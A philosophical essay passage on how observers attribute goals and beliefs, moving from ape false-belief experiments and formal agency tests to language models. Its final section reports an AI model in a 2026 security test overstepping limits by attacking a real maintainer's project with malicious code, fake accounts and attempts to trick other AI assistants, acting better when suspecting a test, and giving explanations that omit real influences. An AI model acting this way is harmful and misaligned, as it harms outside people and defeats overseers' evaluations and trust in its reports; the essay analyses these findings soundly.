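To get round that rule, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues gave their apes different experiences before showing them all the same film (*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, 2019). The psychologist Cecilia Heyes had proposed this kind of test, in which an animal must use its own visual experience to judge what someone else can see. Before the film, each of the 47 apes spent about five minutes in front of a barrier covered in white cloth. For 23 of them, the cloth was opaque. The other 24 had a cloth that looked the same from a distance but that they could see through up close. None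 of the apes had ever watched anyone else use such a barrier.

In the film, a man watches King Kong hide an object and then hurries behind the barrier. King Kong moves the object to another box and then takes it away. The man comes out and reaches between the boxes for six seconds. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque should expect him to search the box where he last saw the object. Apes that had seen through it should know that he saw everything, and should have no expectation about which box he will search.

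Kano and colleagues found no difference between the groups in where the apes looked first. They also scored each ape by taking the time it looked at the expected box, subtracting the time it looked at the other and dividing by the total. An ape that looks for three seconds at the expected box and one at the other scores (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, and an ape with no preference scores 0. On this measure, the 13 apes in the opaque group that looked at either box favoured the expected one, while the 17 in the see-through group showed no clear preference. The difference between the groups was significant (*p* = 0.033).

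The design is clever, but the result is fragile. More than a third of the apes looked at neither box, and only one of the two measures showed an effect. If the measures are independent and each has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly one in ten. The result is more credible because the opaque group repeated the main finding of 2016. The effect remained when the researchers counted only the 11 apes that had not been in the matching condition of the earlier study.

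Earlier tests of the same idea with chimpanzees had mixed results. In one, chimpanzees begged as readily from a person in an opaque mask as from one in a mask they knew to be see-through. But when they could steal food from a competitor, they preferred to reach from behind an opaque screen rather than an identical-looking one they had seen through before.

Attempts to repeat the looking tests with people give another reason for caution. Kano and colleagues report that, with both infants and adults, researchers could usually reproduce the result when the mistaken person had seen the object move to its second hiding place, but not when she had missed that move. Adults know that people can be mistaken, so we can infer little from a failure on this test about whether someone understands false beliefs. The adults' failures also mean that we know too little about what makes apes or humans look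 where they do.

Evidence that does not depend on where apes look is also divided. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), Buttelmann and colleagues found that apes helped a person differently depending on whether he was mistaken about where an object was. In *Differing views* (2016), Karg, Schmelz and colleagues had chimpanzees compete for two food sticks of the same size, one of which looked bigger to the competitor. The competitor chose first, in private. Both chimpanzees and six-year-olds avoided the stick that looked bigger to the competitor more than they did when there was no competitor. But without a competitor, the children chose at random, while the chimpanzees preferred that stick. The chimpanzees may simply have assumed that the competitor liked what they liked.

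Even if apes anticipate mistakes, they may not think about beliefs as such. Lurz, Krachun and colleagues (2022), in *Do Chimpanzees Predict Others' Behavior by Simulating Their Beliefs?*, contrast the usual view, that apes form thoughts about what others believe or perceive, with a simpler model based on simulation. An ape could simulate the man in the film by pretending that the object was still in the first box, noticing where it would search itself, and expecting him to search there. It would not need the concept of a belief, just as Gordon's man with the burglar in his basement does not need a theory of decisions.

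### Why the objection is hard to defeat

After the barrier test, a defender of behaviour rules needs more than the rule that agents search where they last saw something. All the apes watched the same man do the same things, so that rule can't explain why the groups differed. Kano and colleagues themselves show how to repair it. The new rule is that agents search in the last place to which they had a line of sight unobstructed by any barrier the observer has learned is opaque.

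A similar repair is always available, because anyone who reads minds must start from something observable, such as a turned head or a closed door, and end with a prediction about behaviour. If we remove the thought about the mind, we are left with a rule linking circumstances to behaviour. We could do the same for Anna's colleague, and say that he knows only how people behave after hearing about burst pipes. Since this objection applies equally to people, it cannot show that chimpanzees differ from them.

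Defenders of ape mind-reading reply that these rules were devised after the results were known. Heyes and others expected a difference between the groups before anyone had tested for it, based on the idea that apes know what others can see, whereas the clause about barriers was added to the line-of-sight rule only to accommodate such a difference. Krupenye and colleagues add that a separate rule for each experiment fits poorly with the variety of tests that apes pass. This is a good reason to prefer the mind-reading account, but both sides have adjusted their accounts to fit results. When apes failed tests in which they had to choose food, defenders of mind-reading suggested that the apes' understanding was only implicit. When the groups' first looks did not differ in the barrier test, the case for mind-reading came to rest on looking time. Buchanan's rule against rescuing a failed forecast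 should apply to both sides.

A list of rules also differs from a general idea that connects them. Suppose an ape can use four cues to tell whether a rival sees some food, and that five of the rival's possible actions depend on whether he does. The ape needs 20 rules (4 × 5) if it connects each cue directly with each action, but only 9 (4 + 5) if it sums up the cues as "he sees it". With this summary, it has to learn one new rule instead of five when it discovers a fifth cue, such as an odd white cloth. An ape that immediately applies its experience of the cloth to a man's search is therefore more likely to have such a summary than a long list.

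But the summary need not be about minds. Andrews notes that both sides agree that chimpanzees sort what they see into general categories, and disagree only about whether any of these categories are psychological. The ape might be thinking "nothing is in his way" rather than "he sees it". Kano and colleagues cite a study of chimpanzees gesturing to people in mirrors as evidence against this interpretation, since a person can see an ape in a mirror without facing it. A critic could extend the category to include reflected lines of sight. But if he also had to extend it to blindfolds, dim light and mistakes, it would work just as the idea of seeing does, and it would be hard to say what the ape still lacked.

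Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that infants, and perhaps apes, can track where an agent last encountered an object but not what the agent takes it to be. This rival explanation is more useful because it makes its own prediction, that an ape could anticipate that a man will look in the wrong box but not what he will do with a stone he has mistaken for an egg. Kano and colleagues accept that passing a test of mistaken identity like this one would be better evidence that apes understand beliefs.

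Andrews thinks researchers should stop relying on prediction altogether, because people also predict each other in many ways without thinking about beliefs. She proposes letting chimpanzees look for explanations of strange behaviour. For instance, if a keeper who always eats his grapes suddenly pushes them away, a chimpanzee might sniff the grapes to find out what is wrong. This would be a welcome change of method, but a critic could explain the sniffing by a rule about food that others reject.

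### Which criteria chimpanzees meet

In these experiments, chimpanzees were no harder to predict than people. A simple model of rational choice predicted most of what they did. They clearly have purposes. They change their means when circumstances change, and they give up a box when they learn that a stone made the noise. If we ignored what they want and what they take to be evidence, we would miss most of what makes their choices understandable.

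The evidence for reciprocity is weaker. Hurley remarks that if animals do not read minds, they are in effect playing "against nature" even when they compete with each other. The food-competition tests make it likely that a subordinate takes account of what a dominant rival has seen, whether she thinks of it as seeing or as a clear line to the food. But full reciprocity would also require the dominant to consider what the subordinate expects of him. The experiments do not show this, and neither does the chimpanzees' success in competitive games, since pigeons did as well.

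Chimpanzees meet half of the condition for answerability. Unlike the shepherd's whistle, the stone shows the chimpanzee that it had a bad reason for its choice. But the chimpanzee cannot be asked for its reasons or give them, and all its corrections in these experiments were about where the food was. Crusoe could expect the chimpanzee on his island to stop raiding a sack of stones once he had emptied it in front of the animal, but he could not show it that the coconuts in the next sack were his.

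## A simulated walker and the formal tests for agency

A simulation avoids most of the difficulties of experimenting on chimpanzees. Suppose a program moves a dot, called the walker, along a line of squares, one square left or right at each step. An observer can record every move, repeat the run as often as he likes and put food on any square, but he is not allowed to read the program. The walker moves right ten times and reaches some food. The observer wants to know whether it was seeking the food or would have gone right anyway.

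### Bennett's test

Every move the walker makes can be explained by some mechanism, so it isn't obvious why anyone should mention a goal. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, answers that a goal explanation is legitimate when it unites a class of cases that no single mechanism unites, which he calls the unity condition. A thermostat fails this condition because its switch closes whenever the switch's temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens whenever it rises to 70, and this one generalisation covers everything the thermostat does. Bennett concludes that it is false to say the thermostat wants the room to be at 68 degrees, though saying so may be instructive.

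By contrast, an animal that hunts rabbits runs, digs, leaps or keeps still in response to many sights, smells and sounds. No single mechanism covers just these episodes, but in all of them the animal has evidence that what it is doing will get it food. We can therefore predict that it will go after a rabbit, even if we can't say how. The condition comes in degrees, since a goal may unite thousands of mechanisms or only two or three.

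Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, considers an animal that makes the same movement whenever it meets a certain smell, and usually escapes from leopards by doing so. The animal may be using a single mechanism, which Bennett defines as one whose inputs are all of one sensory kind, such as a particular smell, and whose outputs are all of one motor kind, such as a particular use of certain muscles. "Signs of a leopard" is not a sensory kind, because a roar and a paw print have no sensory quality in common. To test whether escape is the animal's goal, we can give it signs of leopards without the smell, and put it where the usual movement would not help. If it still escapes, perhaps after a few trials to learn, we have a reason to explain its behaviour by that goal.

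Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its goals because scientists had discovered a mechanism. Bennett replied that what matters is whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. The reply is sensible, but it makes every conclusion drawn from behaviour provisional. An observer who has tried five different signs of a leopard may have missed a faint smell that accompanied all of them and could by itself explain the animal's response.

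Psychologists have run the walker's experiment with rats. As Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning*, Edward Tolman thought that rats in a maze learn where the food is, while Clark Hull thought that they learn which movements to make. If a rat always starts from the north arm of a cross-shaped maze and finds food in the west arm, it could have learned either the food's location or to turn right. Researchers can tell which by starting it from the south arm, because it now has to turn left to reach the west arm, and turning right again would take it into the east arm.

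Rats do both, depending on how long they have trained and what they can see, among other things. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes an experiment in which researchers ran this test on days 8 and 16, and ordinary rats shifted towards repeating the turn. Both strategies produce the same behaviour on a normal training run, so nobody could have noticed the change without the test.

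*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

### Comparing agents and devices with Bayes' rule

Bennett does not measure how strongly a set of observations favours a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a measure. They treat the system as something that receives inputs and produces outputs, and compare two families of hypotheses about it. A *device* hypothesis specifies directly which output follows which input. An *agent* hypothesis specifies a goal, and derives the outputs by working out what would best achieve it. Each hypothesis assigns some probability to the observed behaviour. Let *D* be the average of these probabilities over all the devices, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand,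 and let *A* be the same average over all the agents. If the observer starts by giving the two families equal chances, Bayes' rule yields

*P*(agent, given the behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Suppose each family contains one hypothesis about the walker. In the first, it seeks food and steps towards it nine times in ten, while in the second it steps right nine times in ten, wherever the food is. If the food is to the right and the walker moves right ten times, both hypotheses give those moves a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The formula then yields one half, so the observer has learned nothing about which hypothesis is correct.

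He now puts the food on the left, and the walker moves left five times. If it seeks food, the probability of these moves was 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If it always goes right, all five were errors, and the probability was 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The ratio is 9⁵, so the odds are 59,049 to 1 in favour of the food-seeking goal.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving among walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices reacted only to the kind of square in front of them and their own last move. With six kinds of square and four moves, there are 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. Their agents knew the map, and each had one balloon as its goal. Both the devices and the agents could make errors. The odds below follow from the probabilities Orseau and colleagues report.

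| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 250 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | device | over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | agent, if agents can change goals | 700 trillion to 1 |
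| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

Most of these verdicts agree with common sense, but two of them depend heavily on which hypotheses the researchers chose. When they considered only agents that never change their goals, the triangle that switched balloons was classed as a device, at odds of about a trillion to one. The random triangle fitted neither family well. The researchers did not include the simple hypothesis that it picks each direction one time in four, which would have made its path about 20 times as probable as the device family did.

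The walker's odds are just as sensitive to the choice of device family. Suppose the family consists of rules such as "go right for ten moves, then left", with the turn equally likely after any of the first fourteen moves. One of these rules fits all fifteen moves as well as the goal does, so the odds in favour of the goal fall from 59,049 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The observer can raise them again by moving the food several more times at random, since no fixed schedule will match the food's moves for long.

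Moving the food does not distinguish a food-seeker from a device that steps towards whichever side smells more strongly of food. Both would go to the same places, so the two explanations remain equally likely. Bennett would prefer the mechanical explanation, because it links one kind of smell to one kind of step, and he holds that a single mechanism should be preferred to a goal when both cover the same cases. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to seal the food under glass, or build a maze where the path to the food at first leads away from the smell.

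Orseau and colleagues also consider including every device that a computer program could describe, and treating shorter programs as more probable. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so they can imitate any agent. If the planner takes 20 extra bits to write, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2²⁰, or about a million to one, however long the observer watches. Penalising programs for the time they take to run weakens this limit. But the time agents spend planning is then not penalised, and everything may start to look like an agent, so they suggest a compensating penalty on agents. These adjustments are reasonable, but nobody can work out the right size of a penalty by watching the walker.

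The method can also count a purely reactive system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues mention a network in the Go program AlphaGo that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it as wanting to win is much shorter than describing it mechanically, which would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, start from a complete description of how a system would behave after any series of inputs. They then imagine a world that responds to the system's actions with new inputs and sometimes produces a success, which the system may be unable to detect. If no other behaviour would be more likely to achieve at least one success in that world, an observer may treat the system as believing that it lives there and trying to succeed. The imagined world need not resemble the real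 one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes as well as what it wants.

Every system passes this test, because in a world where success does not depend on what the system does, no behaviour is better than any other. For any system that never acts at random, there is even a world in which its behaviour is better than every alternative. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show how to construct one in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. Each step brings a three-in-four chance of success, but if the system ever departs from its actual behaviour, it can never succeed afterwards. A walker that always goes right is certain to succeed eventually. One that stepped left on its third move would fail one time in 64, since it would have had only three chances. The observer can therefore say that the walker keeps going right because it believes that it could never succeed after a single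 step to the left.

He cannot rule this out by requiring the walker's supposed beliefs to change sensibly as it learns. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system that behaves optimally for one world will, after each new input, still behave optimally for an updated version of that world. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it must assume the system has not yet succeeded, because nothing the system does after a success matters.

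This is why the second paper questions whether the method Orseau and colleagues propose can tell agents from non-agents. The method assumes that we already have a well-defined class of each. Behaviour doesn't separate the two classes, because the behaviours that a goal can single out are exactly the ones without randomness, and a mechanism can produce all of those too.

Random behaviour does not prove that a system lacks a goal either. McGregor and colleagues describe a driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he stays on the motorway. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which works one time in four.

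The theorem refutes the idea that agents behave in a way that nothing else could. It does less damage to the practice of comparing descriptions. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent by the belief that it must do exactly what it does, and they admit that their framework offers no way to rank attributions. An observer who prefers short descriptions that also cover new cases can still choose "seeks food" over "believes that any other sequence of moves is fatal", but he has to admit that he supplies this preference himself.

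Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, faced a similar problem. If an animal screams when an eagle appears, we could say that it wants to eat the eagle and believes that screaming will kill it. Bennett rules out such explanations by connecting an animal's beliefs to what it can detect in its surroundings, and by assuming that its basic desires stay fairly constant. McGregor and colleagues do not use the first constraint, because they want to find every belief that an observer could consistently attribute.

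In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally that whether something is an agent always depends on a frame of reference. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have that as its goal, so we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective and not of the system.

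Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a position between these two. They prove that an observer can attribute beliefs, though perhaps trivial ones, to any system that keeps conditions within limits the observer has chosen. But they regard the patterns that allow this interpretation as real. This seems right about the walker. The figure of 59,049 depended on which hypotheses the observer compared, but the walker really did turn round when the observer moved the food.

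### The same moves with opposite goals

Even an observer who has decided that the walker has a goal may not be able to tell what it is. Computer scientists often infer people's goals by assuming that people pursue them well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer two things at once: the goal, and the planner, meaning whatever turns the goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that for any goal and any behaviour, some planner leads from one to the other. Three combinations fit the walker:

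| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| To reach the food | makes the move that serves the goal best |
| To avoid the food | makes the move that serves the goal worst |
| None | steps towards food whatever the goal |

Suppose the food is on the right. In the first row, stepping right is worth 1 to the walker and stepping left is worth 0, and the planner picks the step with the higher value. In the second row, stepping right is worth −1 and stepping left is worth 0, and the planner picks the step with the lower value. The walker goes right in both cases, and in all three rows it would follow the food even if the observer moved the food a hundred times.

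The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a goal and planner, and show that reversing both barely changes this length. If each reversal adds one bit, for example, the observer should prefer the first row to the second by 4 to 1, and further observation of the walker will not change those odds.

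For people, the simplest explanations may be even worse. To give a sensible account of what someone wants, we have to decide which of her choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. If we say instead that a person has no goals and simply does what she does, we don't have to decide how much of her offer for the chocolate was an error. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible account is probably more complicated than such empty ones, though they support this part of their case with informal arguments rather than a proof.

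People nevertheless attribute goals and mistakes to each other all the time, and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we did not get these from observation alone. Davidson had reached a similar view by asking how we interpret what people say.

The problem doesn't affect forecasting, because all three rows give the same predicted moves, but it matters to someone who wants to help the walker. He should put the food closer if the walker is trying to reach it, and take the food away if the walker is trying to avoid it and failing. Even with a perfect record of the walker's moves, he couldn't work out which to do from the moves alone.

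### What passing a test shows

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly criticise *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which scores a system by how well we can predict it by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Since every route is equally good, its search looks the same as aimless wandering. Tests on language models also have to allow for lack of ability, because a model that keeps failing may have the goal but not the skill, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes.

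The tests are harder to apply when there is a second mouse. If the second mouse heads away from the cheese, the first has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the second may be counting on that judgement. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become unmanageable. The tests are therefore best suited to parametric choice, where nothing in the environment is reasoning about the agent. The walker's choices were parametric in the sense that, although its observer moved the food, the walker did not try to guess where he would put it next.

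Since Bennett's condition depends on what mechanisms exist, the obvious next step is to look inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard tried this with up to 1,000 small neural networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to identify a network's task from its internal numbers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. But they tested only simple classifiers on the raw numbers, so the result is weak evidence that more refined methods would fail.

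The intentional stance works well for a walker that passes every test, because describing the walker in terms of goals predicts its behaviour well. McGregor and colleagues add that attributing beliefs to a system in their sense does not imply that it thinks or reasons about them. Answerability requires more than predictive success. The walker changed direction when the food moved, but the observer had not asked it for a reason or shown it that its reason was a bad one. If he wrote "that food is poisoned" on the next square, the walker might go straight over the words, even with odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of its having the goal.

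Someone can also be answerable for behaviour that counts as a device's under the tests. Anna's attendance record fits the rule "leaves Thursday meetings at twenty to four" about as well as it fits the goal of collecting her son, just as the walker's first ten moves fitted both hypotheses. Suppose her son changes schools and no longer needs collecting, but she keeps leaving at the same time out of habit. A device is now clearly the better model of her behaviour. Her colleague can still ask her why she is going, and she may realise she no longer has a reason and sit down again.

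## Language models that act and give reasons

A chimpanzee can change its choice when it sees the stone, but it cannot tell anyone why it chose. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues, and companies train it further to answer questions and carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Unlike the chimpanzee, it nearly always gives a fluent answer when asked for its reasons, but it is unclear whether that answer has anything to do with what the model did.

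That doubt became practical in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to get into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted a malicious code change to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

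Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the run for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they had been invented for the exercise.

### Predicting a model

In one way, a language model is easier to predict than anything in the earlier cases. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment), and anyone who runs it can read these probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that this makes a model's preferences easier to inspect than a person's. The program then adjusts the probabilities by a setting called temperature and uses them to pick a word at random. If the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "tea" over "coffee" at temperature 1, they are 16 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 2 to 1 at temperature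 2. Someone with a copy of the network, the same text and the same random numbers could in principle reproduce every word.

Running a copy of a model is not the same as having a law of behaviour. To forecast a long task this way, the forecaster has to carry out the whole task, including any web pages the model visits, and he learns only what happened in that case. Laws that cover new cases have to come from experiments, as they do for rats and chimpanzees.

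Like Vaughn, the philosopher Christian List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a predictable choice can still be free. So being able to calculate a model's next word does not by itself make the model fall short of Anna.

### Preferences on paper and in practice

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models' choices between outcomes are coherent enough to count as values. Choices are coherent in the economist's sense if one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the chooser always takes the outcome with the higher number. This rules out cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and someone who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a consistent ranking only about once in ten million attempts. Mazeika and colleagues found high coherence even though they had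 sampled the preferences independently, and more of it in larger models. They concluded that value systems have already emerged in AI, and that in some cases a model valued itself above people.

Coherence alone cannot support that conclusion. A program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet is perfectly coherent but wants nothing. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses stricter tests. Its six indices measure how closely forced choices follow the axioms of utility theory and restrictions on the odds of choosing one option over another. A natural restriction of this kind is that adding juice to a menu should not change the odds of choosing tea over coffee. But the paper describes the one-word choices it measures as fast and associative, so even doing well on all six indices would not show that a model weighs its options.

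A more damaging criticism concerns the forced choice itself. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes a model's stated preferences (the principles it endorses when asked in general terms) from its revealed preferences (the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations). Economists have long known that the two diverge in people. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that how well a model's stated and revealed preferences match depends heavily on whether the model may decline to choose. They measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

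When models could answer "neutral" or abstain about their principles but still had to choose in the concrete cases, the correlation rose substantially, because this removed the weakest preferences. When they could also abstain in the concrete cases, the correlation fell to about zero or below, because they so often stayed neutral. Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's stated preferences into its instructions, but this did not reliably make its choices match them on a set of dilemmas about AI risk.

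Suppose a decorator makes a client choose between every pair of ten shades of white. Her choices may form a consistent ranking, which may even predict what she would choose if she had to do it again tomorrow. If the decorator lets her say "I don't mind", she says it for 40 of the 45 pairs. Both results are true of her, and both may be true of the models. The ranking helps predict more forced choices, but it is a poor guide to what, if anything, she would defend in an argument.

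A model can also state a preference without having to act on it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore made twenty models from ten companies perform the tasks they chose. All twenty had similar preferences, and they tended to avoid obscene questions and questions about particular regions. The paper suggests that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that the aims of training do not easily explain them. Such close agreement between rival companies' models calls for a common cause, and training on much the same texts is an obvious candidate. A common cause would not make the preferences unreal, since people also get many of theirs from a shared upbringing.

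Long tasks give better evidence of purpose than questionnaires do. In one of AISI's later simulated tests, Mythos 5 noted that it could not send email, that a CAPTCHA had stopped it from opening an account, and that the plan would fail unless a new software release appeared. It had tried several means to one end and given up those that failed, which is what Hurley required of an animal that acts for a reason, and is much more than the walker did when it followed its food.

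### Anticipating other people

In the July incident, Mythos 5's plan also relied on how other people would react, since inventing several users who want the same change only makes sense if the maintainer is likely to give way to them. When the researchers questioned it, the model also offered theories about the designers of the exercise. It argued that real developers rarely advertise that an AI assistant reads their files, so the designers must have planted the advertisement as a hint. The fugitive at the river reasoned about his pursuer in much the same way. The model's inference was wrong, because plenty of real programmers use such assistants and say so, but it was still a theory about what the designers intended.

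*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in 2026, reports that researchers disagree about whether models can work out what others think or have only learned shallow patterns that produce the same answers. Povinelli raised the same objection about chimpanzees. It is no easier to answer for language models, because they were trained on an enormous amount of text in which people explain each other's behaviour.

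Reciprocity also complicates the tests. After the incident, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a tempting target that was out of bounds. OpenAI makes the GPT models below, and Anthropic makes the others.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
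| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The reasons help predict what a model will do. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but if the reasons they gave are their real ones, GPT-5.5 might attack once the obstacles are gone.

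Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look much better, but they also suspected far more often that they were taking an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Suppose a model attacks in 60 per cent of the runs it does not suspect are tests and in none of the runs it does. If it suspects 95 per cent of its runs, testers will see it attack in 3 per cent of them, the same rate as a model that attacks 3 per cent of the time whether or not it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment. Crusoe's law about Friday failed in a similar way once Friday had a reason to break it.

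GPT-6 Astra poses the reverse problem. In 89 per cent of its runs, it correctly stated that the replies it was getting were fabricated. If it believed its target was fictional, its attack is weaker evidence of what it would do to a person, though the attack still broke the rules of the exercise.

Chai and Railton hope that reciprocity will also restrain artificial agents. They argue that any agent with goals needs some freedom, security and resources to pursue them, and so has the same reason as a person to accept rules against coercion and deception, and to help stop any one agent from dominating the others. Crusoe and Friday divided the reef for similar reasons. The argument works best for agents that will meet again. A run of Mythos 5 that ends when it captures the flag will not deal with the maintainer again, so how well the argument applies depends largely on whether the agent is the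 run or something that outlasts it.

### What a model knows about itself

Mary could find out whether she would smoke by consulting her record, as anyone else could, or by making up her mind. Binder and colleagues looked for something like inside knowledge in language models in *Looking Inward* (2024). Their experiment had three steps:

1. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers to questions nobody had yet put to it. (For example, if someone asked it to name an animal, would the name begin with a vowel?)
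2. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour.
3. They tested both on new kinds of question.

The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it, and the first model's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. The second model had been trained on the same behaviour, so Binder and colleagues concluded that the first had "privileged access" to facts about itself.

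*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler explanation that other researchers have since offered. Models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most of all. Once these researchers allowed for similarity, they found no further advantage in being the same model. On this explanation, the first model did what Goldman thought we do with Mr Tees. It used its own way of answering as a stand-in for that of the model it was asked about, and the stand-in was perfect because that model was itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* accepts that models predict themselves better and attributes this to access to their own learned concepts, but finds no proof that they are aware of how they process anything. It also mentions a test in which either of two rules would fit a situation and the model had to predict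 which one it would follow. All the models did only slightly better than chance.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model introspects only if it judges itself more accurately than an outsider with the same evidence. In one study, models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature setting was high or low. Any reader can infer a high temperature from a wild sentence, so the paper compared the models' judgments with those of other models given the same prompt and sentence. The models could seem to introspect without being more accurate than an outsider.

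The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from an experiment discussed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). Researchers trained models to make choices using randomly selected weights. A model might, for example, give a flat's light three times as much weight as its size. Asked in a separate conversation, the models could report their weights. Untrained models could not guess them (the correlations between their guesses and the real weights were 0.10 and −0.01). The trained models could not see their earlier choices, so they had not inferred the weights from those. But training may have stored the fact "I care about light" alongside the habit of choosing light flats, much as Mary may know she is stubborn because her mother always told her so. To count a report as introspection, *Can LLMs Introspect?* also requires that it come from monitoring the process that produced the decision. In the paper's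 own tests, a simple classifier that saw only the numbers representing the input words did as well as the model, so the model could have done the task without introspecting.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It also describes more direct evidence about the reasons models give. In 2023, researchers showed models multiple-choice questions in which the right answer always came first. The models began to favour the first answer, but when asked to explain a choice, they generally gave other reasons. In later experiments, researchers planted hints in the questions. The models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

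People also give explanations that leave out what influenced them, as the shoppers did when they preferred the tights on the right and praised the quality of the fabric. But a model's explanation is easy to check. A researcher can run the question again without the hint and learn what influenced the model, even when its explanation left that out. Mary's doctor similarly knew more about her Fridays than she did, and she could still use what he told her. Inaccurate introspection does not rule out answerability, which depends more on whether a model changes course when it learns that its reasons are bad.

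### Asking one question and watching another run

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this with the July incident. A long task produces more text than a network can take in at once, so the software occasionally replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model resume its task, with a simulator supplying harmless replies, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

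With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. But its conduct did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. (If its true rate of stopping were 11 per cent, it would still continue in all 25 runs about one time in twenty.) When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

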